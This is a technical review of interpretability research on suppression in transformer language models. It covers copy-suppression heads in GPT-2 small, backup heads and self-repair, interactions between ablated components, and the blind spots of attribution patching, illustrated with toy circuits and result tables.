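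The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. It is 82% when the effect is measured by the change in average prediction error, which lets improvements on some tokens cancel damage on others, and 45% when every change counts regardless of direction. The same kind of ablation "explains" more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though L10H7 scores highest. A score of 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

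It is unclear why training produces such heads. Removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model slightly underconfident instead of overconfident, so the head may exist to moderate predictions. It may instead have formed to stop earlier components from copying too readily. It could also offset a side effect of using one matrix for both encoding and prediction, but that can't be the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in models with separate matrices. L10H7 also partly compensates for damage elsewhere, because ablating the name movers leaves it with less to suppress.

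### Suppression can develop later than copying

If suppressing heads exist to restrain copying, a model that has learned to copy but not yet to suppress should make characteristic mistakes. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found such a stage in the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published training snapshots per model. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, against 50% for guessing. By the end of training, it strongly preferred the correct name. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout the dip. The rate also fell below 50% in all nine further training runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting parameters.

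Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two computations that develop at different times. Some heads already copy the repeated name when the head that will later suppress it barely works. To test whether heads were already copying the name, they looked for heads that made the early model worse. In the 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed the first screening. They then kept their selection unchanged and tested it on new prompts.

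Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt is a poor test because the other prompt contains different names, so the result would mix the effect of removing one name with the effect of inserting another. Suppose the test prompt repeats "John" and the replacement comes from a prompt where the heads copy "Mary". The logit difference would rise because the replacement promotes "Mary", even if the original outputs had not lowered it.

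To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin used a *control-mean replacement*. They averaged each head's output at the final position over many prompts in which no name was repeated, with the names in both orders. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. The average gives one fixed vector per head that favours no particular name. Replacing the heads' outputs with these vectors raised the logit difference in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80.

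A rise in the logit difference shows only that the correct name's logit rose relative to the repeated name's. The researchers therefore also compared the correct name with an unrelated name that was not in the prompt. All four models improved on this stricter measure, but in two of them the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero effect.

To check that the heads copy names, the researchers changed only the information these heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. In every model, the heads' output shifted towards the substituted name.

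To find the suppressor, they mean-ablated each head in the fully trained model and chose the one whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. In the 160-million-parameter model, this was L8H9. It gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit, which helps because "John" is the wrong answer. It attends to the same position as an S-inhibition head but lowers a token's logit as a negative head does. When accuracy was lowest during training, L8H9 gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it gave 85%.

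This timing could be a coincidence, so Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's fully trained parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

| Model size | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | Share of eventual improvement | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% | 89% |
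| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% | 81% |

The share compares the gain from the transplant with the gain over the rest of training. At 160 million parameters, for example, the transplant raised the logit difference by 1.60, and the rest of training raised it by 4.54. The transplanted head had only the early model's activations to work with, so the early model must already have supplied much of the information the head needs. The remaining 32% to 65% of the improvement depends on changes elsewhere. The fully trained models don't rely on this one head either, since their accuracy was still between 78% and 99% after it was ablated.

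It is unknown why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may reflect the training data. The researchers suggest testing this by changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

In two separately trained GPT-2 models, ablating the head that eventually became a suppressing head likewise had almost no effect early in training and a substantial effect at the end. In OLMo, another open model, and in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, disrupting the information about the second "John" helped early in training and hurt later, but this doesn't show that those models contain a similar suppressing head.

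### Do other models and tasks show the same thing?

The closest comparison is GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the parts of the name-completion circuit there, but its negative head, L19H1, helps the model answer correctly, whereas those in GPT-2 small work against the answer. L19H1 attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that name, which makes it the most important head for getting the answer right. A head is called negative because it lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so its effect on a task depends on which token that is. GPT-2 medium also has heads that lower the logit of the right name, and McDougall and colleagues found that two of the three strongest have the attention pattern expected of copy suppression.

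Merullo and colleagues also tested GPT-2 medium on a different task, in which the prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, but not the inhibition heads. These were active on the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours, so their outputs didn't help the later heads select the right one. Replacing those outputs with ones from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

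The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Adjusting four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in name completion raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the name-completion circuit. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition heads and the heads that copy the answer works on more than one task. But the connection became useful only after the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally solves the colour task by suppressing wrong answers.

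A head can also look like a copy suppressor without working like L10H7. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies a token while another attends to the same token and suppresses it. The two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output, and it seems only to fine-tune the result. L10H7, by contrast, comes after the heads whose predictions it suppresses. Matching attention and opposite outputs in two heads are therefore not enough to establish copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it.

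For larger models, some of the evidence comes from tracing credit for a prediction backwards through the model rather than from intervening on the suppressing heads. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) do this in *Every Component is a Lookup*, using a single run and changing no activations. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention of the repeated name kept its credit while the second mention's was suppressed. The pattern disappeared in GPT-2 small when they ran matched prompts without a repeated name. These results fit the idea that models of every size detect the repetition, but they don't identify a suppressor or show what removing one would do.

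*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" rather than name completion. It tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

In Gemma 3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, some heads normally attend to "Spain" and help retrieve "Madrid". When negation works, these heads attend to "Spain" less, so they support "Madrid" less. Restoring the information they normally carry from "Spain" increased the preference for "Madrid" again. Other heads still indicate that the answer should be a city, and certain neurons promote an alternative such as "Paris".

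This is closer to S-inhibition than to copy suppression, because the model weakens the heads that promote an answer instead of directly lowering the answer's logit at the output. This mechanism may also explain some of the failures. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, apparently because the suppression was too weak to overcome that confidence. L10H7 is better suited to suppressing strong predictions, since it attends more to a token when earlier components predict it confidently.

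Suppression also occurs in other models, but the most detailed accounts of it are of GPT-2 small. The list of 26 heads and their roles describes how that model completes sentences built from 15 templates and their variants, with single-token names. It leaves out the MLP layers, even though the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are ablated. The copy-suppression account covers much more varied text but concerns a single head, and McDougall and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

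Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this circuit is also the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components in realistic language models, largely because people worked it out by hand and tested groups of heads together. A new method that recovers the same heads has therefore matched an incomplete reference. Because a negative head can suppress the right name in one model and the wrong name in another, success on GPT-2 small is also weak evidence that the method will interpret suppressors correctly in other models.

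## Why does testing one component at a time miss suppression?

Most attribution studies change one component, measure the effect, restore the component and move on to the next. This works well if each component's effect doesn't depend on what the others are doing. Suppression doesn't meet that condition, because a suppressor has an effect only when something drives its target, and a double preventer has an effect only when there is a suppressor to block. Circuits with two components are enough to show the problem.

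### Three toy circuits

In the first circuit, a double preventer D keeps a suppressor S quiet, which leaves the output T active:

D = 1, S = max(0, 1 − 2D) = 0, T = max(0, 1 − 2S) = 1.

The second has a primary P and a backup B, and its output is their sum:

P = 1, B = max(0, 1 − 2P) = 0, output = P + B = 1.

The third is a plain chain, in which A activates C and C produces the output:

A = 1, C = A = 1, output = C = 1.

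All three circuits output 1. The table shows how far the output drops when we set one or both components to zero and recompute everything else.

| Circuit | First component alone | Second component alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double prevention (D, S) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup (P, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain (A, C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the double-prevention circuit, S is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing. A researcher would probably discard S, even though D matters only because it suppresses S. Ablating D lets S rise to 1, and T falls to 0. Ablating A in the chain also reduces T to 0, so D looks like an ordinary promoter even though it contributes nothing to T. In the backup circuit, both components look irrelevant when ablated one at a time, but the output disappears when both are ablated together.

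Ablating both components shows the differences. In double prevention, removing S undoes the damage from removing D. This can't happen in a toy circuit made only of promoters, where each removal either lowers the output or leaves it unchanged.

Whether we find S also depends on the replacement value. Suppose D is 0 on a contrast input, so that S is 1 and T is 0. Patching this value of S into the clean run lowers T from 1 to 0, so S now looks important. But patching D alone or both together also lowers T by 1, and the chain gives the same three results. Zero ablation therefore distinguishes the two circuits but misses S, while resample ablation finds S but makes it look like a link in a chain. (Gradients give a third result, because a tiny change to S affects T but a tiny change to D does not.) Recording the second component's activity while patching the first distinguishes the circuits, because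 patching D raises S from 0 to 1, whereas patching A lowers C from 1 to 0.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller traces such failures to the counterfactual idea of causation, under which an event isn't a cause if something else would have produced the same effect. He uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break it, this is *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, it is *preemption*. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw.

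Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, since P produces the output and also stops B from producing it. He writes that ordinary ablation would find P and miss only B. In the toy circuit it finds neither, because B replaces P completely. His claim holds when B replaces P only partly. If B could restore the output only to 0.7, removing P would lower the output by 0.3, and a sensitive enough test would find P but underestimate its importance.

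Overdetermination is harder to detect because no component changes its activity in a way that reveals it. Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its maximum, so removing one has little effect.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates, an OR gate (either component is enough) gives drops of 0, 0 and 1, the same as the backup circuit, so ablation results alone can't distinguish a backup that P suppresses from a second cause that was active all along. An AND gate (both components are needed) gives 1, 1 and 1, the same as the chain. Double prevention matches neither gate, because removing the second component restores what removing the first took away.

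Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. An outcome may therefore not depend on the first event in a chain, even if each event depends on the one before it. The same thing happens in a network when a component promotes an answer and also activates another component that suppresses that answer. If A adds 1 to the output and N responds by subtracting 1, the output is zero. N depends on A and the output depends on N, but removing A leaves the output at zero.

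Mueller expects chains in neural networks to break like this by default, because many routes connect any two components. The exception is a bottleneck through which all of A's influence must pass. The whole residual stream after a layer would qualify, but it is too coarse to explain much. He therefore recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins.

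Mueller illustrates this with a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which he and other researchers had previously found in a small Pythia model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but didn't show what activated it. Mueller reran the search using that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found earlier features for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The same method could be used to search for what controls a suppressor, but keeping every local connection would soon make the circuit too large to understand.

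Mueller argues that the components missed by one-at-a-time tests may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these tests will keep missing the same kinds. He is responding to the objection that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many combinations to test. His argument is plausible but hard to check, because checking it would require knowing what the tests missed.

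Effects in networks come in degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing causes in these puzzles. Mueller acknowledges that this makes partial causes easier to handle. But A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A barely affects the output. Researchers also tend to apply a threshold at the end and count everything above it as part of the circuit, which makes the causes all-or-nothing again. A primary whose measured effect has shrunk from 1 to 0.3 could easily fall below such a threshold.

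Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component has a visible effect of its own. His argument is stronger for preemption, which already had documented examples.

He suggests testing components in both directions, by ablating active ones and injecting high activations into inactive ones. This works in the toy circuits, where setting S to 1 lowers T to 0 and setting B to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2. However, it shows only what S and B could do if active, and neither was active on the clean input. Another approach is to remove P while holding B at its actual value of zero, which makes B a *witness* in formal causal models. The output then falls to 0.

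### Self-repair in language models

When researchers ablate an important component, later components often compensate for part of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays.

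"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measured each layer's importance in two ways: by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and by how much that logit fell when the layer was ablated. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and can also disrupt later layers. To find out why, the paper measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect.

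Another part of the compensation came from some late MLP layers, which push the top answer down, but less so when the attention layer that promotes it is gone. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the ablation was at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing less. Much of what looks like one component replacing another is therefore suppression that weakens when its target is removed.

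Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, although its direct effect was x, because the later component stops subtracting 0.7x, not because another component replaces the first. This arrangement is called *erasure*.

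Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda then looked at single heads instead of whole layers, and at ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

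If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later heads in several model families showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later components made up for almost none of the head's contribution, and sometimes for more than all of it, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial direct effects, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the result of ablation. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation scores by adding back a fixed percentage.

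Some self-repair comes from the final normalization rather than from another head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have larger effects on the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If removing the head scales up the rest by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so ablation lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

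Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after capping the share on each token between 0 and 100%. They present the figure as rough, and elsewhere describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A large apparent backup effect under zero ablation may therefore be an artefact. Researchers can guard against this by freezing the divisor at its original value.

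Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where the final MLP layer repaired the most, and no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of them. Averaging over many prompts would therefore make each of these suppressors look minor.

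Copy suppression contributes to self-repair in the same way. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads attended to "Mary" less and so suppressed it less, which accounted for 39% of the total change. Backup heads instead attend to names more once the name movers stop copying them, and then copy the names themselves. The 39% applies only to this task and to repair by attention heads.

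It is less clear how the name movers suppress the backups. Removing the part of the name movers' output that predicts "Mary" from what the backup heads read made little difference to most of them, even though that part would be the obvious signal. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. But they also note that heads doing more basic jobs, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups, which counts against it.

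Suppressors can also compensate for each other. When McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7, its usual target stayed strongly predicted, which gave the second negative head, L11H10, more to suppress. Ablating either head alone therefore underestimates how much suppression the two provide.

Rushing and Nanda think this is only a small problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so researchers will usually keep the same ones even if their measured effects shrink. This reasoning applies to primaries, but not to a backup that has no measurable effect to begin with. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component until someone removes the primary.

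Erasure may also be more common in some other models than in GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, without any ablation. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern. Opposing directions alone don't prove that one layer responds to another, but when the researchers intervened on the earlier layer, the next one adjusted its correction to match. If layers in these models do respond this way, ablating one also removes some of the correction it would have triggered, which makes it look less important than its own output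 suggests.

### Measuring an interaction

The *interaction* between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the toy circuits, this gives

- double prevention: 0 − (1 + 0) = −1
- backup: 1 − (0 + 0) = +1
- chain: 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

Double prevention and the chain have the same interaction, although double prevention depends on suppression and the chain contains none. To see why, we can also calculate the interaction as the change in the second component's effect once the first is removed. The next table shows the results for all three circuits, and for erasure with x = 1. An effect is the drop in output when a component is removed, so a negative effect means the output rises.

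| Circuit | Effect of removing the second component | Same effect once the first is gone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double prevention | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Chain | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |

C goes from useful to irrelevant in the chain, while S goes from irrelevant to harmful in double prevention. The interaction is the same in both cases because it measures only the change in effect, which is a fall of 1. Similarly, a positive interaction may mean that an idle component has become useful or that a harmful one has stopped doing harm. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore include the separate effects.

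Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions of both signs in GPT-2 small, using prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. Mean-ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects and gives an interaction of about +0.22. Each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other, though both have clear effects on their own. Layer 0 had negative interactions with each of the next three layers, as it would if they depended on its output. But double prevention also gives a negative interaction, so the sign doesn't rule out suppression somewhere between the layers.

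The interaction between the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit and GPT-2 small's other 118 heads is also negative, at about −2.5. On 860 of 1,000 prompts, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Among the toy circuits, only double prevention behaves this way. But the other 118 heads started out raising the logit difference, as in the chain, and ended up lowering it, as in double prevention. Removing the circuit changed their contribution from 1.44 to −1.08.

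### A head and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define an interaction between a single component and the rest of the model, which is easy to confuse with an interaction between two components. It compares the component's effect when everything else runs on the clean input with its effect when everything else runs on the contrast input. Write Y for the output and M for the component:

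- Noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M from the contrast input)
- Pure indirect effect = Y(contrast, with M from the clean input) − Y(contrast)
- Interaction with the rest = noising effect − pure indirect effect.

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*. Noising measures this effect plus the interaction, so a low noising score can mean either that the component does little or that the rest of the model offsets its effect.

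In the backup circuit, the two kinds of interaction have opposite signs. Let the input x drive both components, so that P = x and B = max(0, x − 2P), with x = 1 on the clean input and x = 0 on the contrast input. Denoising P raises the output from 0 to 1. Noising P has no effect, because B takes over. P's interaction with the rest of the model is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, while its interaction with B is still +1. The signs differ because P matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean input, where B can take over, but matters more once B has been removed.

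The interaction with the rest of the model is zero if the component has the same output on both inputs, or if nothing else that reaches the later layers changes between them. It is also zero if later layers simply add the two changes together. In general,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_R,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_R is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction can't exceed the product of the sizes of the two changes and the maximum curvature. This explains why noising and denoising agree so well when the clean and contrast inputs differ by a single word.

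Some benchmarks are too easy to expose this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into network weights, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was negligible for every component and input pair they tested, so a method could do well on those networks without being tested on a backup.

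On name completion in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the interactions are often larger than the effects researchers set out to measure. The contrast prompts here use three unrelated names. Each figure is an average over 1,000 prompt pairs, and they don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction with the rest | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
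| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by noising, because the rest of the model compensates for most of its loss. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers also rank lower by noising, dropping from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

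The problem is reversed for L8H6, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Denoising this head puts its steering signal into a prompt that contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The name movers have no "Mary" to copy, wherever they attend, so L8H6 appears to do nothing. Its importance shows up only in the clean run. The same applies to the nine heads that detect the repetition. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by pure indirect effect, and neither ranking finds both groups.

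The negative heads are less affected. L10H7 ranks last of the 144 heads on both measures because it suppresses "Mary" directly, and this effect depends little on the rest of the model.

For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts is larger than its average, so a head's role on a given prompt may differ from its average role.

### Pairs of heads

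A head's interaction with the rest of the model is a single number that covers many relationships, which may have opposite signs. L8H6 has an overall interaction of +1.24, but its interaction with each of the nine heads that supply its information is negative, as it is for components in a chain, and reaches −0.50 with L5H5. In total, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a repetition-detecting head, and every interaction was negative.

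All eight interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative heads were positive. Ablating L8H6 halved the harm done by each negative head, from 1.25 to 0.62 for L10H7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for L11H10. This resembles erasure much more than backup. Without L8H6, the name movers probably favour "Mary" less, so the negative heads have less to suppress.

In the pairwise results, all four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions with the rest of the model, as P does in the toy circuit. But for three of them the interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so a negative interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show that a head stands in for the name movers. L10H2 has only a small interaction with the rest of the model (−0.07), yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. L11H2 changes from lowering the logit difference by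 0.36 to raising it by 0.24 under the same removal.

The loss of the name movers changes L10H7's effect more than that of any of the eight backup heads, by 1.52 compared with 0.60 for L11H2. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that negative heads do much of the repair in this task. But erasure can't be the whole explanation, because a suppressor with nothing left to suppress should have no effect, whereas L10H7 becomes helpful. It may then be suppressing "John" more than "Mary".

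GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair is still feasible, but it is not always enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their separate effects, all their pairwise interactions and the interactions within every larger group. Suppose a primary component has two backups, and any one of the three can produce the full output. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every separate effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Their importance shows only when all three are removed. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, so finding such groups requires a way to choose which sets to test.

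## What do gradients and attribution graphs leave out?

Every ablation needs its own run of the model. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the 2.7 billion neuron activations that *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients, or draw a graph of the features active on one prompt. Both methods start from the network's state on the clean input, where a fully effective suppressor has already silenced its target and a fully effective double preventer has already silenced the suppressor it acts on.

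### Activation change times gradient

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the result of an intervention without carrying it out:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − clean activation) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the output metric changes as the component's activation moves very slightly from its clean value. A head's activation is a vector, so the method multiplies each entry by its own gradient and adds the results. Two forward runs, one on each input, and one backward pass give an estimate for every component in the model.

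The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation, but a silenced component makes the response nonlinear. In the toy double-prevention circuit, D = 1 gives S an input of 1 − 2D = −1, well below its activation threshold, so S stays at 0, which leaves T at 1. Lowering D to 0.99 raises that input only to −0.98, which changes neither S nor T. D's gradient and score are therefore zero, although ablating D removes the whole output.

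The score for S depends on the replacement value. T falls by 2 for each unit of S, so the gradient is −2. S is already 0, so zero ablation doesn't change it and the score is 0 × −2 = 0. Replacing S with its value on the contrast input, which is 1, gives a score of 1 × −2 = −2. T actually falls by only 1, because it can't go below zero.

In the backup circuit, the gradient attributes the whole output of 1 to P, so the estimated effect of removing P is −1. Removing P actually changes nothing, because B takes over. The error is arguably useful, since the estimate matches the effect of removing P while holding B at zero and so identifies the component that normally produces the output. However, researchers usually use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist, which they then check with real interventions, and at that stage they would discard P as a false positive. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge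 that patching can miss components when later ones compensate, and that their accuracy measures don't count these cases as errors.

The gradient also shows that S would lower T if something activated it, since the slope of T with respect to S is −2. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients to search for inactive features that would have a large effect if switched on. This search would list S, but it would also list many features that no ordinary input activates at the same time as T. It also wouldn't show that D is the reason S is inactive.

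### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two common reasons for these misses, and both can hide suppression.

The first problem is *attention saturation*. When a head gives nearly all or nearly none of its attention to a position, a small change in its query barely affects the weights, but a large change can reverse them. Suppose a head chooses between two names, and the right one's score is higher by 5, so that name gets 99.3% of the attention. A patch that lowers this lead by 10 cuts the right name's share to 0.7%, a drop of about 99 percentage points. The gradient estimate is a drop of only 7 points, because it extrapolates from the nearly flat slope at the starting point. A head that strongly affects where another head attends may therefore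 get a very low score.

To fix this, the researchers recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less computation than two extra forward runs, and it removed most of the errors they saw among attention components. But the correction applies only to the queries and keys themselves, so an earlier head that suppresses by writing into a later head's query, as the S-inhibition heads do, still gets its score from the ordinary gradient.

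The second cause is *cancellation* between direct and indirect effects, which erasure creates. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output and a later suppressor responds by subtracting 0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the suppressor's response by 10%, the estimated total effect is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To reduce these errors, Kramár and colleagues use *GradDrop*, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. In this example, blocking the gradient through the suppressor's layer raises the estimate to 1. In a 12-layer model, this would raise the average from 0.01 to about 0.1, which happens to be correct here. GradDrop needs an additional backward pass for nearly every layer. It greatly improved the rank of three neurons on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain.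 Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the effects cancel on some prompts and not on others.

*AtP\**, which combines the two corrections, would still miss D in the toy circuit. D can affect T only through S, and its gradient along that path is already zero. Blocking a layer can't restore it. The scores are also unsigned, so they don't distinguish a suppressor from a promoter of equal strength.

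A separate check from Kramár and colleagues, which patches random sets of components outside the shortlist and uses the results to bound the size of any missed effect, could help. With enough runs, it would indicate that the shortlist is missing a component as important as D.

### Two corrections from 2026

A gradient treats the output as a straight line, so an obvious improvement is to include its curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use

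corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives of the output metric. They found that the curvature comes mainly from the network after the component, and not from the component's own activation function. A correction based only on the activation function gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

The curvature at the starting point is also a poor guide to the effect of large changes. Another version of the method therefore divides the change into several steps and recomputes both terms at each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last row gives the computation required per head and prompt.

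| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| **Backward passes** | 1 | 2 | 10 |

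In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot so far that it more than doubled the error. In all five models tested on factual completion, the error was still between 32% and 64% after five steps.

To save computation, Zhang and Wang correct only the estimates whose curvature term is large relative to the gradient term. On GPT-2 name completion, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Any estimate of exactly zero counts as unreliable under this rule, so D would be selected for correction.

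Whether the correction then works depends on the number of steps. The toy circuits are piecewise linear, so their curvature on the clean input is zero and one step changes nothing. Five steps evaluate D at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. At 0.4, S has become active and T has a slope of 4 with respect to D. The slope is zero at the other four points, so the estimate is 4 × −0.2 = −0.8, close to the true value of −1.

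| Intervention | True change in output | Attribution patching | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| S from 0 to 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S from 0 to 1 (contrast value) | −1 | −2 | −1.2 |
| P from 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

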